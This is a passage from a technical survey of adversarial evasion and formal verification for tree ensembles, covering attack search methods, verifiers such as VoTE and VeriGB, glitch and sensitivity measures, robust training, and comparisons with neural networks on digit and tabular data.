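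The estimate must again be optimistic for the attacker, meaning that it may be too high but never too low. For each remaining tree, it adds the highest compatible leaf value to the target's score and the lowest to each rival's score. It then subtracts the strongest rival's total from the target's. Suppose classes A, B and C have scores of 4, 5 and 3 so far, A is the target, and one tree remains. One of its leaves adds 3, 2 and 0 to the three scores, and the other adds 1, 0 and 2. The estimate gives A a score of 7 and its rivals 5 and 3, for a lead of 2. But A can only tie with B, at 7 to 7 or 5 to 5, because the estimate takes A's score from one leaf and B's from the other.

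The same framework can check ordinary robustness in one search by minimising the correct class's lead over the highest-scoring other class. If the minimum is positive, the model classifies every input in the region correctly. Pairwise comparisons already check robustness correctly, so the framework's main benefit is for targeted attacks.

For boosted trees, the joint search takes considerably longer than the pairwise searches. On handwritten digits, it averaged 0.84 seconds per problem, while the pairwise searches together took less than 0.01. The joint search has to cover the trees of all ten classes at once, instead of two at a time. In a random forest, every tree serves all the classes, and the times were similar, at 1.09 and 1.13 seconds. Devos and colleagues limited the models to 20 boosted trees per class to avoid timeouts, so the results don't show how the joint search would perform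 with hundreds of trees per class.

### Choosing which features to search

Evasions of one model tend to change the same few features. Cascioli and colleagues use this to speed up both Veritas and the MILP by searching trees pruned to those features. A mixed version falls back on the full search.

To choose the features, the method first attacks 100 inputs and counts how often each feature changes. It then tests the most frequently changed 5% of features on another 100 inputs. If the search over these features misses too many evasions that the full search finds, the method tries 10%, 20% and 30% in turn, each on a new batch. If all four tests fail, it uses 40%, since beyond that point the full search is more efficient.

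The test asks how high the true miss rate could be, given the misses in the batch. If M out of N inputs are misses, the number of misses in a random batch of n follows the hypergeometric distribution:

P(k misses) = C(M, k) · C(N − M, n − k) / C(N, n),

where C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from M. From this, the method computes the highest miss rate that is still plausible, and it accepts the features if that rate is below 25%. The overall confidence is 90%, so the four tests share a 10% chance of error, or 2.5% each. In practice a set of features passes with about 16 misses or fewer out of 100.

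In the final version of the paper, the chosen sets contain 17% of the features on average. Misses average 7.5% and reach at most 17.1%, both somewhat higher than in the preprint. The final version also covers GROOT forests, which are random forests trained to resist small changes. The table summarises the speedups over the full search for ten datasets and three kinds of model.

| Attack | Smaller trees only | Average | Mixed | Average |
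|---|---|---|---|---|
| MILP | 2.3 to 11.8 times | 6.4 | 1.4 to 8.6 times | 3.8 |
| Veritas | 1.4 to 36.2 times | 10.6 | 1.1 to 20.5 times | 3.6 |

The average speedup over both attacks is about 9 times for the smaller trees alone and 4 times for the mixed version. The largest speedups, 36 and 21 times, come from Veritas on a GROOT forest trained on clothing images.

The mixed version needs the full search for only 10.5% of inputs on average, but these can include the slowest ones. On a boosted model of the vehicle dataset, Veritas was 15.6 times faster on the smaller trees but only 1.9 times faster in the mixed version. The mixed version used the full search for 14% of the inputs, and those accounted for most of its running time.

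The speedup also depends on the time limit for the quick search. For Veritas on a random forest trained on clothing images, a limit of 0.01 seconds per input made the mixed version 3.2 times faster than the full search. With a limit of one second, it was only 1.1 times faster because the quick search spent too long on a few hard inputs.

The mixed version finds an evasion whenever the full search would, but not necessarily the nearest one. If the quick search succeeds, the method accepts that evasion, even though changing a fixed feature may give a smaller one. An evaluator can therefore use the mixed version to measure robust accuracy, but using it with the MILP would overestimate the average r*.

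Cascioli and colleagues also compared the full Veritas search with LT-Attack on four boosted models. The two found evasions equally often, but Veritas was 25 to 60 times faster, taking 0.8 minutes instead of 48 for 10,000 handwritten digits. Because Veritas searches for the model's most confident mistake within a fixed distance rather than the smallest change that causes a mistake, its altered digits look less like the originals than the MILP's do.

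These ensembles had at most 50 trees, and the MILP runs on forests were limited to 25. In tests on handwritten digits, running time grew much faster with tree depth and number of trees for the full search than for the pruned search, so pruning may save more time on bigger models.

Another way to reuse work is to list all of a model's valid leaf tuples once and search that list for each later question. *OC-space* (ICML 2026) finds that this is often feasible in practice, even though the number of tuples can be huge. Many verification questions then take time linear or quadratic in the length of the list, and the method can be faster than verifiers built for a single task.

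## Logic solvers, abstract interpretation and checks over all inputs

### Listing every region

VoTE ("Verifier of Tree Ensembles"), an older tool described in *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles*, also goes through every valid leaf tuple, but it checks each one immediately instead of storing a list. It starts with the whole input space as a single region with a score of zero. The first tree cuts this region into its leaf boxes and adds the matching leaf value to each box's score. Each later tree cuts the resulting pieces in the same way. VoTE drops empty pieces along the way, so on the three-tree example it would end with the eight regions. A separate property checker then tests each region and its score against a requirement.

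VoTE tests robustness at one input by starting from the box of points within L∞ distance ε of that input. The table shows results for models that use six features to predict whether two moving vehicles will collide. The attacker could change each feature by up to 0.05, and most features range from 0 to 1. Times are totals for 3,000 test inputs.

| Model | Trees | Depth | Accuracy | Robust inputs | Time |
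|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 20 | 5 | 93.4% | 44.5% | 1 s |
| Boosted trees | 25 | 15 | 96.0% | 33.8% | 511 s |
| Random forest | 25 | 10 | 90.0% | 50.3% | 286 s |
| Random forest | 25 | 20 | 94.5% | 29.6% | 42 min |

Deeper trees were more accurate but less robust. Adding 25 noisy copies of every training example raised the deepest forest's robustness slightly, to 32.7%, but verification then took almost 15 hours, probably because noisy data leads to longer branches and so more regions to visit. The tool's developers consider it practical for up to 25 trees on data with few features.

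### Splitting only where necessary

A proof of robustness rarely requires examining every region. *Scaling up Memory-Efficient Formal Verification Tools for Tree Ensembles* (Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani, 2021) describes a later version of VoTE that splits a region only when a rough calculation is inconclusive. The calculation uses abstract interpretation, a technique for analysing computer programs that replaces exact values with simpler sets containing them, such as intervals, and runs the program on those sets. The result includes every output that can occur and may include some that can't.

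Suppose VoTE checks the input (3, 3) in the example at radius 1, so a and b both run from 2 to 4. Tree 1 can only give −2, tree 2 gives between −1 and +2, and tree 3 gives between −2 and +2. The sum lies between −5 and +2, so the property checker returns "unsure". VoTE then picks a tree and splits the region along its leaves. Splitting on tree 2 gives two parts:

- If b < 4, tree 2 gives −1 and the sum is at most −1.
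- If b = 4, tree 2 gives +2, but tree 3 can no longer reach its +2 leaf, so the sum is again at most −1.

Both parts pass, so VoTE doesn't have to split on tree 3. If the check on a part were inconclusive, VoTE would split that part on another tree. Once it has split on every tree, the score is exact, so the method is complete.

Starting with tree 1 would have achieved nothing, because only one of its leaves is within reach. VoTE takes the trees in the order the model file lists them, so reordering the file can change the running time. The search needs very little memory because it never goes deeper than the number of trees.

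Ranzato and Zanella's verifier, SILVA, combines rough bounds and splitting in a similar way. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani ran both tools on the same digit models, using one processor core and a limit of 60 seconds per image. The attacker could change each pixel by one step, out of the 255 between black and white.

| Model | Trees | Depth | SILVA | VoTE | Unsolved, SILVA | Unsolved, VoTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
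| Random forest | 50 | 10 | 6,664 s, 51 GB | 4,101 s, 0.13 GB | 33 | 20 |
| Random forest | 75 | 5 | 9,710 s, 51 GB | 7,860 s, 0.07 GB | 91 | 84 |
| Boosted trees | 100 | 10 | 136 s, 9.6 GB | 83 s, 0.16 GB | 0 | 0 |
| Boosted trees | 150 | 10 | 7,745 s, 35 GB | 6,795 s, 0.23 GB | 73 | 68 |

These times cover the whole test set, so the average image takes under a second. A few hard images take most of the time. On the 75-tree forest, the 84 images that VoTE failed to solve account for about 5,000 of its 7,860 seconds. Going from 100 to 150 boosted trees made VoTE about 80 times slower. Because VoTE uses little memory, it can check many images in parallel. With 32 cores it finished the 75-tree forest in under five minutes, although it left 11 more images unsolved.

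Calzavara, Ferrara and Lucchese apply abstract interpretation to a wider range of attackers. They describe the attacker as a set of rewriting rules and translate both the trees and the rules into an ordinary computer program. The analysis is sound, but it may report an attack that no real input achieves.

### Formulas for a logic solver

Another approach writes the model and the attack as one logical formula and uses a general-purpose solver for the search. A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver looks for values that make true a formula combining "and", "or" and "not" with arithmetic. *Verifying Robustness of Gradient Boosted Models* (Einziger, Goldstein and colleagues, 2019) uses an SMT solver in its tool VeriGB.

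Each leaf becomes a statement that the input passes all the tests on the leaf's path and that the tree outputs the leaf's value. Joining a tree's leaves with "or" describes the tree, and joining the trees with "and" describes the ensemble. For the input (3, 3) at radius 1.5, the example becomes:

- (a < 5 and t₁ = −2) or (a ≥ 5 and t₁ = 1);
- (b < 4 and t₂ = −1) or (b ≥ 4 and t₂ = 2);
- (a < 4 and t₃ = −1) or (a ≥ 4 and b < 3.5 and t₃ = 2) or (a ≥ 4 and b ≥ 3.5 and t₃ = −2);
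- 1.5 ≤ a ≤ 4.5 and 1.5 ≤ b ≤ 4.5;
- t₁ + t₂ + t₃ > 0.

The fourth line forces t₁ to be −2, so t₂ and t₃ must both be 2. That requires b to be both at least 4 and below 3.5, so no values satisfy the formula, which proves that the input is robust at this radius. At radius 2, the solver would find an evasion such as (5, 3).

VeriGB first removes unreachable leaves, as merging does. With more than two classes, it checks each wrong class in a separate thread, and the first thread to find an evasion stops the others. The constraints must be linear, so the method handles the L∞ and L1 norms but not L2.

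The table gives results for 200 handwritten digits, again with pixel changes of one step. The tool ran on a 36-core machine with a limit of ten minutes per image.

| Trees | Depth | Accuracy | Proved robust | Evaded | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 94.4% | 39.5% | 60% | 0.5% |
| 50 | 8 | 96.4% | 53.5% | 40.5% | 6% |
| 100 | 8 | 97.0% | 29% | 29.5% | 41.5% |
| 100 | 10 | 97.3% | 15% | 25% | 60% |

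For the last model, we can conclude only that between 15% and 75% of the images are robust. Among models with few timeouts and nearly equal accuracy, 100 trees of depth 4 were provably robust on 53% of images, compared with 27.5% for 18 trees of depth 20. This agrees with the vehicle results, where shallower trees were also more robust.

The table below compares the four verifiers.

| Verifier | Sound | Complete | Attacker | Models |
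|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriGB | yes | yes | L∞ or L1 | boosted trees |
| VoTE | yes | yes | L∞ | boosted trees and random forests |
| SILVA | yes | yes | L∞ | boosted trees and random forests |
| Program analysis | yes | no | rewriting rules | decision tree models |

Soundness also depends on rounding. A random forest can sum its trees' outputs and then divide by the number of trees, or divide each output before summing, and the results can differ slightly on a computer. VoTE therefore uses the same number format and order of operations as the software that runs the model. A proof that assumes exact arithmetic might not hold for the deployed program if a score is very close to zero.

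### From test points to all inputs

Robustness at test points does not guarantee robustness at other inputs, but some requirements must hold there too. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani illustrate this with ACAS Xu, a prototype system that advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. They trained 45 boosted models to imitate it, each with 200 trees of depth 10. The models had to meet ten requirements over large ranges of inputs. One was that if the vertical separation is large and the last advice was a weak left turn, the system must either repeat that advice or report no conflict.

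Every training example satisfied all ten requirements, and the models were more than 95% accurate. VoTE still found violations of four requirements. Most checks took about a second per model, and the slowest took ten minutes.

Robustness can't be required for all inputs, because any model that predicts both classes has a boundary between them, and two inputs on opposite sides of it can be arbitrarily close. *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* (Zhao, Toda and Kitamura, 2025) therefore uses a weaker condition, which applies only if the model's confidence in its prediction exceeds a threshold κ. If confidence changes gradually, it is low near the boundary, so the condition doesn't apply to inputs there.

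Tree ensembles can violate even this weaker condition because their scores jump. In the example, the input (4.95, 3.55) has a score of −5, which the usual conversion for boosted trees turns into a 99.3% probability of class −1. Raising a by only 0.05 and lowering b by 0.1 gives (5, 3.45), which has a score of +2. Einziger and colleagues found a similar jump in a trained model. Changing pixels by at most three steps turned a "1" classified with 95% confidence into a "7" classified with 90% confidence.

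Global checks are also much harder to run, because the search can no longer stay within a small region around one test point.

### Features that should not matter

A bank may want to know whether a customer's age alone can change a loan decision. A model is sensitive to a set of features if two inputs that differ only in those features can get different classes. A model can be sensitive to a feature even if changing that feature never flips the prediction at a particular test point. At (3, 3) in the example, no change to b can flip the prediction, but the ensemble is still sensitive to b because at a = 6, raising b from 3 to 3.5 lowers the score from +2 to −2.

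This is useful against evasion when the attacker controls only certain features. If a fraud detector is provably insensitive to those features, changing them cannot turn a detected fraud into an accepted payment, even for transactions unlike any in the test set.

Ahmad, Tayal, Gupta and Akshay proved at ICLR 2025 that the problem is NP-hard. Their solver looks for pairs of inputs that the model classifies differently with high confidence. It uses pseudo-Boolean constraints, which are linear inequalities over variables that are 0 or 1. Naik, Garg and colleagues (2026) report in *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* that the solver can find sensitive pairs in reasonably large ensembles. Devos and colleagues also describe how Veritas can search over two inputs at once to answer this kind of question.

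A sensitive pair may matter little in practice if no real customer resembles either input, so the improved MILP of Varshney and colleagues favours pairs close to the training data.

### Glitches

*Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models* (Chandra, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) studies a more specific fault called a glitch, which consists of three inputs that differ in only one feature, where the output falls and then rises as that feature increases, or rises and then falls. The glitch's magnitude is the smaller of the two jumps divided by the distance between the outer inputs, so a large magnitude means a big reversal over a short distance.

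The negative strip in the example is a glitch. When a = 6, the score drops from +2 to −2 at b = 3.5 and rises to +1 at b = 4. The smaller jump is 3 and the outer points can be just over 0.5 apart, so the magnitude is just under 6.

Chandra and colleagues found a glitch in a model that predicts whether a breast tumour is malignant. As the average number of concave points on the cell outlines rose from 0.0507 to 0.0526 and then 0.0539, the predicted probability of malignancy went from 80% to 29% and back to 71%. Three oncologists independently confirmed that this makes no medical sense. However, the input has a standard error of −0.6 for the cell radius, and standard errors can't be negative, so no real patient could have these values.

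Glitches are meant to be a better warning sign than ordinary robustness failures, many of which are harmless. A verifier checked the neighbourhoods of 2,200 test points from the ijcnn1 dataset and found 258 robustness failures. In 35 cases, nearby training examples had both labels, so a boundary was expected there. In another 137, all nearby training examples had the same label, which makes a boundary suspicious. A search of the same neighbourhoods found only 34 glitches. Some glitches may be legitimate too, since a risk can be higher at both ends of a range than in the middle.

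Finding glitches is NP-complete, even for trees of depth 4. The proof again uses one small tree per clause of a 3-SAT formula, but makes two copies of each. One set of copies is active when a control feature is low, the other when it is high, and neither in between. The output therefore drops to zero in the middle, and the drop is large enough to count as a glitch only if some assignment satisfies every clause. The paper's related result that a glitch needs thresholds in two different trees is not quite right, because a single tree that tests the same feature twice can output +1, −1 and +1 as that feature increases.

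The search tool, Vikriti, extends the MILP of Kantchelian and colleagues with a copy of the variables for each of the three inputs. It found at least one glitch in each of 15 models with 4 to 1,000 trees. Finding any glitch above a low magnitude took 107 seconds on a model with 1,000 trees of depth 4. The search for the largest glitch hit its limit of 5,000 seconds on five models. A local search around one test point took less than a second.

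Chandra and colleagues also tried Z3, the SMT solver that VeriGB uses. It timed out for every feature on ten of the 15 models. These included two models with only 60 trees, for which the MILP solver averaged 4 and 29 seconds per feature. A MILP seems the better choice for large ensembles.

Training for robustness reduced the largest glitch from 0.070 to 0.018 on breast-cancer and from 0.112 to 0.022 on diabetes, but made almost no difference on ijcnn1 and webspam.

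### How much of the input space is affected

A yes-or-no check fails a model whether it has one tiny flaw or flaws everywhere. Zhao and colleagues instead measure the share of the input space where a violation is possible. Suppose a and b in the example both run from 0 to 10. Changing b alone can change the class of every input with a ≥ 5 and no others, so a violation is possible in half the space.

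Their tool, BoxQTE, uses an SMT solver to find pairs of leaf tuples with opposite classes where an allowed change leads from one to the other. It then calculates the volume of the region in the first tuple's box where that change is possible. At any time, it can count the unexamined volume as entirely affected or entirely safe, which gives an upper and a lower bound on the affected share. Examining the largest boxes first tightens the bounds faster.

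On models with 50 boosted trees of depth 3, BoxQTE computed the exact share in all 25 tests, in 131 seconds on average. Changing only the customer's age could flip the prediction for 8.2% of the input space in a bank marketing model, but for 0.04% in a credit model. Ordinary testing can easily miss violations as rare as those in the credit model. The best of four testing tools found 1,930 violations in an hour, while BoxQTE located the affected regions in 27 seconds and could then generate almost a million examples. The comparison favours BoxQTE because the testing tools had no access to the model's internals. BoxQTE is limited because the number of box pairs grows exponentially with the number of trees.

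XCount, by Naik and colleagues, counts sensitive grid cells instead of measuring their volume. The user chooses how many thresholds the sensitive features may cross and how much the score must change. In the example, if b may cross one threshold and the score must change by more than 3, four of the nine cells count as sensitive. In two of those four, the prediction stays at class −1 because the score only moves between −1 and −5.

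To save time, XCount handles each pair of sensitive-feature settings separately and estimates the combined total by random sampling. In the experiments, each estimate had at least a 90% chance of being within 10% of the true count. With 30 minutes and 4 GB of memory per problem, XCount solved 1,552 of 3,194 problems on ensembles of 10 to 100 trees, while the next best method solved 721. XCount solved fewer than half of the problems with more than 400 thresholds.

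Naik and colleagues suggest that a regulator could require a credit model to be sensitive on at most 1% of the input space. The percentage from BoxQTE or XCount would not be the share of customers affected, because BoxQTE gives equal weight to common and very unusual combinations of features, and XCount gives a tiny cell the same weight as a huge one. A count of cells also depends on where the model's thresholds lie, so to compare models trained with different amounts of regularisation, Naik and colleagues divided the space using the thresholds of all the models together. On this common grid, stronger regularisation generally led to fewer sensitive cells.

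## Are boosted trees more brittle than neural networks?

On handwritten digits, ordinarily trained boosted trees are more brittle than neural networks, probably by a wide margin. On tabular data, the ranking varies with the dataset, the network and the attack. Boosted trees trained to account for an attacker can withstand much larger changes to their inputs, so the brittleness is not inherent to the model type.

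### The 2016 comparison

The claim goes back to Kantchelian and colleagues, who trained seven models to tell a handwritten 2 from a 6. They used 11,876 training images and 1,990 test images, each with 784 pixels scaled from 0 to 1. They chose digits partly because pixels can vary independently.

| Model | Settings | Test error | Smallest evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 1,000 trees of depth 4 | 0.25% | exact |
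| Random forest | 80 trees, depth up to 22 | 0.20% | exact |
| Logistic regression, L1 penalty | linear | 1.5% | exact |
| Logistic regression, L2 penalty | linear | 1.5% | exact |
| Convex polytope machine | 30 linear classifiers per digit | 0.20% | exact |
| Neural network | hidden layers of 60, 60 and 30 units | 0.25% | best effort |
| RBF-SVM | Gaussian kernel | 0.25% | best effort |

An RBF-SVM is a support vector machine that scores an input by its similarity to stored training examples. The convex polytope machine has thirty linear classifiers for each digit, takes the highest score from each set, and predicts the digit with the higher result. It is equivalent to a shallow neural network. All the models except the two linear ones had practically the same accuracy, since an error of 0.25% means five wrong test images and 0.20% four.

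Kantchelian and colleagues then took 100 test images that every model classified correctly and looked for the smallest change that would evade each model under L0, L1, L2 and L∞. Boosted trees and random forests were the easiest to evade under all four norms. Even the linear models, which made about six times as many errors, needed larger changes. The RBF-SVM appeared hardest to evade, and the neural network and the polytope machine were about equally hard.

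The attack methods differed across models, as the last column of the table shows. An exact solver found the true r* for the trees, the linear models and the polytope machine. For the neural network and the SVM, gradient descent, or a search over one pixel at a time for L0, gave only upper bounds on r*. The experiment may therefore overstate the gap between these two models and the trees, and it doesn't establish that the SVM was the most robust.

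The results for the polytope machine address part of this objection. They are exact, and the model was harder to evade than the trees even though its accuracy was the same. Weak attacks therefore don't explain why the trees ranked last among the five models solved exactly.

It is harder to generalise from one task and one small network with 150 hidden units. In *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019) retrained the boosted model with the same settings and found an average r* of 0.064 under L∞, or about 16 of the 255 steps between black and white. On all ten digits, the ordinary boosted model of Zhang and colleagues had an average r* of 0.014. So r* can differ more than fourfold between tasks and models, even within one collection of digits.

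### The same attack on both models

The comparison is fairer when trees and networks face the same attack. Cheng and colleagues ran their hard-label OPT attack on both, using all ten digits. For boosted trees, the average L2 change was 0.55 after about 32,000 queries. For a convolutional network, it was 1.05 after about 52,000 queries and 1.01 after about 126,000. The trees were therefore easier to evade, with changes about half as large. They were also less accurate, at 98.1% compared with 99.5%.

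However, the same attack can be much more accurate on one model than on the other. On the network, OPT came within 2% of the 0.99 that a gradient attack by Carlini and Wagner achieved with full access to the model. Hard-label attacks can have much larger errors on trees. When Chen and colleagues ran OPT on the model for the digits 2 and 6, it found an average L∞ distance of 0.168, while the exact value was 0.064.

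The error can be large enough to reverse the ranking. On the ten-digit boosted model of Zhang and colleagues, the related Sign-OPT attack averaged 1.20 under L2, while the true r* averaged 0.043. An evaluator comparing that 1.20 with the network's 1.01 would conclude that the trees were slightly more robust. ZOO's failure on XGBoost is a more extreme case of the same problem.

A better comparison uses the strongest available attack on each model. When the attacker has full access to both models, the averages are 0.99 for the network and 0.043 for the boosted trees, a ratio of about 23. The figures come from different papers, and the network's is only an upper bound. But the Carlini and Wagner attack would have to overestimate the network's r* by a factor of more than 20 for the ranking to reverse. This makes the 2016 ranking more convincing for digits, since the network was larger and the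 task had ten classes.

### Tabular data

*On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025) compared nine models on credit scoring, phishing detection and survival in intensive care. Two of them, TabPFNv2 and TabICL, are tabular foundation models, transformers pretrained on synthetic tables. They take a new task's labelled examples as context instead of being trained on them. The table gives the percentage of positive-class inputs that each model classified correctly before and after an attack that respects the datasets' constraints.

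| Model | Credit | Phishing | Intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 67.9 → 10.3 | 97.4 → 16.3 | 80.4 → 35.7 |
| Random forest | 64.6 → 27.5 | 95.9 → 48.3 | 49.3 → 11.0 |
| STG (network) | 66.0 → 52.6 | 93.3 → 56.9 | 77.6 → 63.6 |
| VIME (network) | 67.1 → 2.8 | 92.5 → 47.1 | 72.3 → 50.3 |
| TabTransformer (network) | 70.2 → 5.6 | 93.6 → 8.3 | 75.5 → 46.0 |
| RLN (network) | 68.1 → 0.0 | 94.4 → 10.6 | 77.5 → 60.9 |
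| TabNet (network) | 67.5 → 0.3 | 93.4 → 9.1 | 79.7 → 5.5 |
| TabPFNv2 | 59.7 → 9.0 | 97.1 → 25.2 | 70.7 → 30.8 |
| TabICL | 59.6 → 10.2 | 96.7 → 20.2 | 75.5 → 30.5 |

Under attack, XGBoost did better than four of the five conventional networks on credit, three on phishing and one on intensive care. The networks differ more from each other than from XGBoost. On credit, for example, they range from 0% to 52.6%. The two foundation models are close to XGBoost on all three datasets.

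These figures probably overstate how robust the trees are. The attack first follows the gradient and then runs a genetic search, and only the search works on trees. The search was also too short to find every successful evasion. When Djilani and colleagues raised it from 50 to 200 iterations on the phishing dataset, the accuracy of both foundation models fell by more than half.

Their own transfer tests confirm that the attack on the random forest was weak. On the credit dataset, the direct attack reduced the forest's accuracy to 27.5%, but inputs made to fool the VIME network reduced it to 6.5%. Both attacks had the same budget, so the forest's true robust accuracy is at most 6.5%, and it no longer ranks second on that dataset. An attack designed for trees might also lower the robust accuracy of the other tree models.

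Raj, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, found a much larger difference in the opposite direction. They trained a random forest and two neural networks to classify network traffic as benign or as one of eleven kinds of attack. They call one of the neural networks a CNN, although it consists of fully connected layers. They measure the perturbation size ε in standard deviations of each feature.

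| Attack | "CNN" | LSTM | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.1% | 99.4% | 99.98% |
| One gradient step, ε = 0.01 | 95.5% | 85.0% | 26.8% |
| 40 gradient steps, ε = 0.01 | 85.4% | 68.6% | 26.9% |
| 40 gradient steps, ε = 0.1 | 28.7% | 29.6% | 28.0% |

The forest was tested only on inputs made to fool the "CNN", which put the attacker at a disadvantage, yet its accuracy still collapsed at the smallest budget, so this particular forest is brittle. But its features include a flow's ID number and timestamp. If each kind of attack was recorded in its own session, a forest could reach near-perfect accuracy by learning when each session took place, and a tiny shift in the timestamp would then be enough to fool it. The forest's accuracy under attack is also close to the 26.9% share of benign traffic in the test set, so it may have labelled nearly everything benign. That would be a serious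 flaw in this detector but weak evidence about forests in general. At the largest budget, all three models did about equally badly.

Some other tests of tabular foundation models concern poisoning, where the attacker corrupts the data the model learns from. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026) flipped the labels of the context examples closest on average to all the others. Accuracy fell by 3.7 percentage points for TabPFNv2, 3.3 for TabICLv2 and 2.8 for a third model, Mitra. An attacker who can only edit a loan application has no access to those labels, so these results don't show how easily the models can be evaded.

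### Thresholds without margins

One likely cause of brittleness is how ordinary training chooses thresholds. A tree-building algorithm scores each possible threshold by how well it separates the classes, and the score depends only on which side each example falls on. An example just past the threshold counts as much as one far from it.

Chen and colleagues illustrate the problem with ten data points. Ordinary training picks a split on one feature that classifies eight of them correctly, but all ten lie so close to the threshold that an attacker can make the split misclassify every one. A split on the other feature classifies only seven correctly, but those seven stay correct under any attack of the same size.

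Their alternative is to choose the feature j and threshold η with the best worst-case score:

max over j, η of [ min over ‖δᵢ‖∞ ≤ ε of S(j, η; x₁ + δ₁, …, x_N + δ_N) ],

where S is the usual score and the attacker can move each training example xᵢ by up to ε per feature. Only examples within ε of the threshold can switch sides. Finding their worst arrangement is NP-hard in general, so for boosted trees the algorithm tries just four: it leaves them all in place, moves them all left, moves them all right, or swaps the two sides. It uses the lowest of the four scores.

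This directly tests the explanation, because the rest of the boosting procedure stays the same. The table shows the exact average r* under L∞, with features scaled from 0 to 1.

| Dataset | r*, ordinary | r*, robust | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 2 vs. 6 | 0.064 | 0.315 | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| breast-cancer | 0.201 | 0.406 | 96.4% | 97.8% |
| diabetes | 0.047 | 0.114 | 77.3% | 78.6% |
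| cod-rna | 0.034 | 0.054 | 96.5% | 88.0% |
| ijcnn1 | 0.031 | 0.037 | 98.0% | 95.9% |

On the digits, r* rose almost fivefold with practically no loss of accuracy, so most of the brittleness on the 2016 task came from the choice of splits. Some of the robust models also had deeper trees, but depth is unlikely to explain the gain. Chen and colleagues varied the depth of ordinary models on all ten digits, and none came close to the robust ones.

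Margins explain less of the brittleness on cod-rna and ijcnn1, where robust training lowered accuracy and improved r* only modestly. The classes in those datasets may lie close together, in which case any accurate model would be brittle.

Raj and colleagues attribute the brittleness of boosted trees to sudden jumps in a tree's output, and argue that the smooth boundaries of neural networks take larger changes to cross. The robust models are evidence against this. Their outputs jump just as suddenly, yet Chen and colleagues verified 78% accuracy for one of them on all ten digits at an L∞ budget of 0.2. Robustness depends on the distance from an input to the nearest change of class, which can be large even when the output is a step function.

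### Shared features and small changes that add up

Brittleness can also arise when many trees test the same few features, because one change then affects them all. In the three-tree example, raising a to 5 flips both tree 1 and tree 3. Similarly, among the linear models in the 2016 experiment, the one with the L1 penalty, which concentrates the weight on a few pixels, was clearly more brittle than the one with the L2 penalty, which spreads the weight more evenly. The large-spread ensembles of Calzavara and colleagues also fit this explanation, since keeping different trees' thresholds apart often raised robust accuracy.

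Under L∞, the attacker can also change every feature slightly. Each tree in a boosted model usually contributes little to the score, but there may be hundreds of them. If each crossed threshold moved the score by 0.05, for example, 200 crossings would move it by 10. Goodfellow and colleagues gave a similar explanation for neural networks, arguing that they are nearly linear around each input, so small changes to many features add up. Kantchelian and colleagues point out that boosted trees are extremely non-linear and still easier to evade. But a sum of many small steps can be approximately linear over a larger range, so the explanation may apply to trees too.

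The evidence for this is mixed. Chen and colleagues found that ordinary boosted models generally became more robust as they added trees on the digit and clothing images, but less robust on some other datasets. Having many trees is therefore not enough to make a model brittle. Tiny changes to many pixels also cannot explain the results under L0, where shared features are a more plausible cause.

### Evading inputs in unusual leaf tuples

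Evading inputs tend to reach combinations of leaves that ordinary inputs rarely reach. In 2023, Devos and colleagues used this to detect attacks on deployed ensembles. Their method compares the leaves a new input reaches with those reached by each known input in the predicted class, and counts the trees in which the leaves differ. If even the closest match differs in many trees, the input is suspicious.

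Suppose the known class 1 inputs in the three-tree example all lie near (7, 6) and reach the leaves +1, +2 and −2. The smallest evasion from (3, 3) is (5, 3), which reaches the leaves +1, −1 and +2. Its score of +2 is higher than their +1, but it reaches a different leaf from all of them in two of the three trees.

This suggests why small evasions are so common. Training adjusts the sum of the trees only where there are examples, and hundreds of trees create a huge number of regions that contain none. The failure of the region-based attack on digits supports this explanation. The attack searched only regions that contain a training image, so the nearest evasions must usually lie in regions without one.

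Equally accurate trees can also fail on different inputs. In *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026) listed many small decision trees with nearly the same performance on a task. They then generated all the allowed changes that fool the best tree and tested the other trees on the changed inputs. Trees whose predictions on ordinary data differed more from the best tree's were more accurate on these inputs.

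Part of this follows from a simple inequality. If L is a tree's error rate on the attacked inputs and H is the share of those inputs on which two trees disagree, then

|L(tree 1) − L(tree 2)| ≤ H.

If there are only two classes and the attack fools the best tree on every input, a tree that disagrees with the best tree on 30% of the attacked inputs is right on exactly that 30%. In the experiment, disagreement on ordinary data helped predict disagreement under attack.

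Hsu and colleagues suggest that a defender could switch to a different tree after discovering an attack. But a tree that withstands the attack is not necessarily more robust, because the attack was aimed at another model. An attacker who targets the replacement can compute, in linear time, the smallest input change that evades it.

### Hardening against the wrong norm

Kantchelian and colleagues found that adversarial boosting, a defence, can make a model more brittle. The attacks they added to the training data in each round changed up to 28 pixels per image, too few to make a 2 look like a 6 to a human reader. The hardened model made four errors on the test set, one fewer than the ordinary boosted model. It appeared more robust than even the RBF-SVM under L0, but it was significantly easier to evade than the ordinary boosted model under L1, L2 and L∞.

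The evidence that hardening helps under L0 is weaker than the evidence that it hurts under the other three norms. The hardened model's distances are only upper bounds on r*, so its improvement under L0 may be smaller than measured. Under the other three norms, these upper bounds are already below the ordinary model's exact values, so a better attack could only widen the gap.

Chen and colleagues suggest that the method failed outside L0 because the early trees are not trained on the attacks found in later rounds. Those trees stay in the final model and may remain its weak point. This can't be the whole explanation, since the early trees had the same disadvantage under L0, where the method seemed to work. The choice of training attacks probably matters more. Those attacks changed a few pixels by any amount, so training did not discourage thresholds that a slight change to many pixels could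 cross. The hardened trees were also deeper, which left room for more such thresholds.

Training against L∞ changes had no such side effect in Chen and colleagues' single-tree tests. On the breast-cancer dataset, their robust splitting rule raised the exact average r* from 0.173 to 0.463 under L∞, from 0.270 to 0.534 under L1, and from 0.209 to 0.504 under L2. But Wang and colleagues found that L∞ training gave almost no protection against a large L2 budget.

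## Constraints and costs on tabular data

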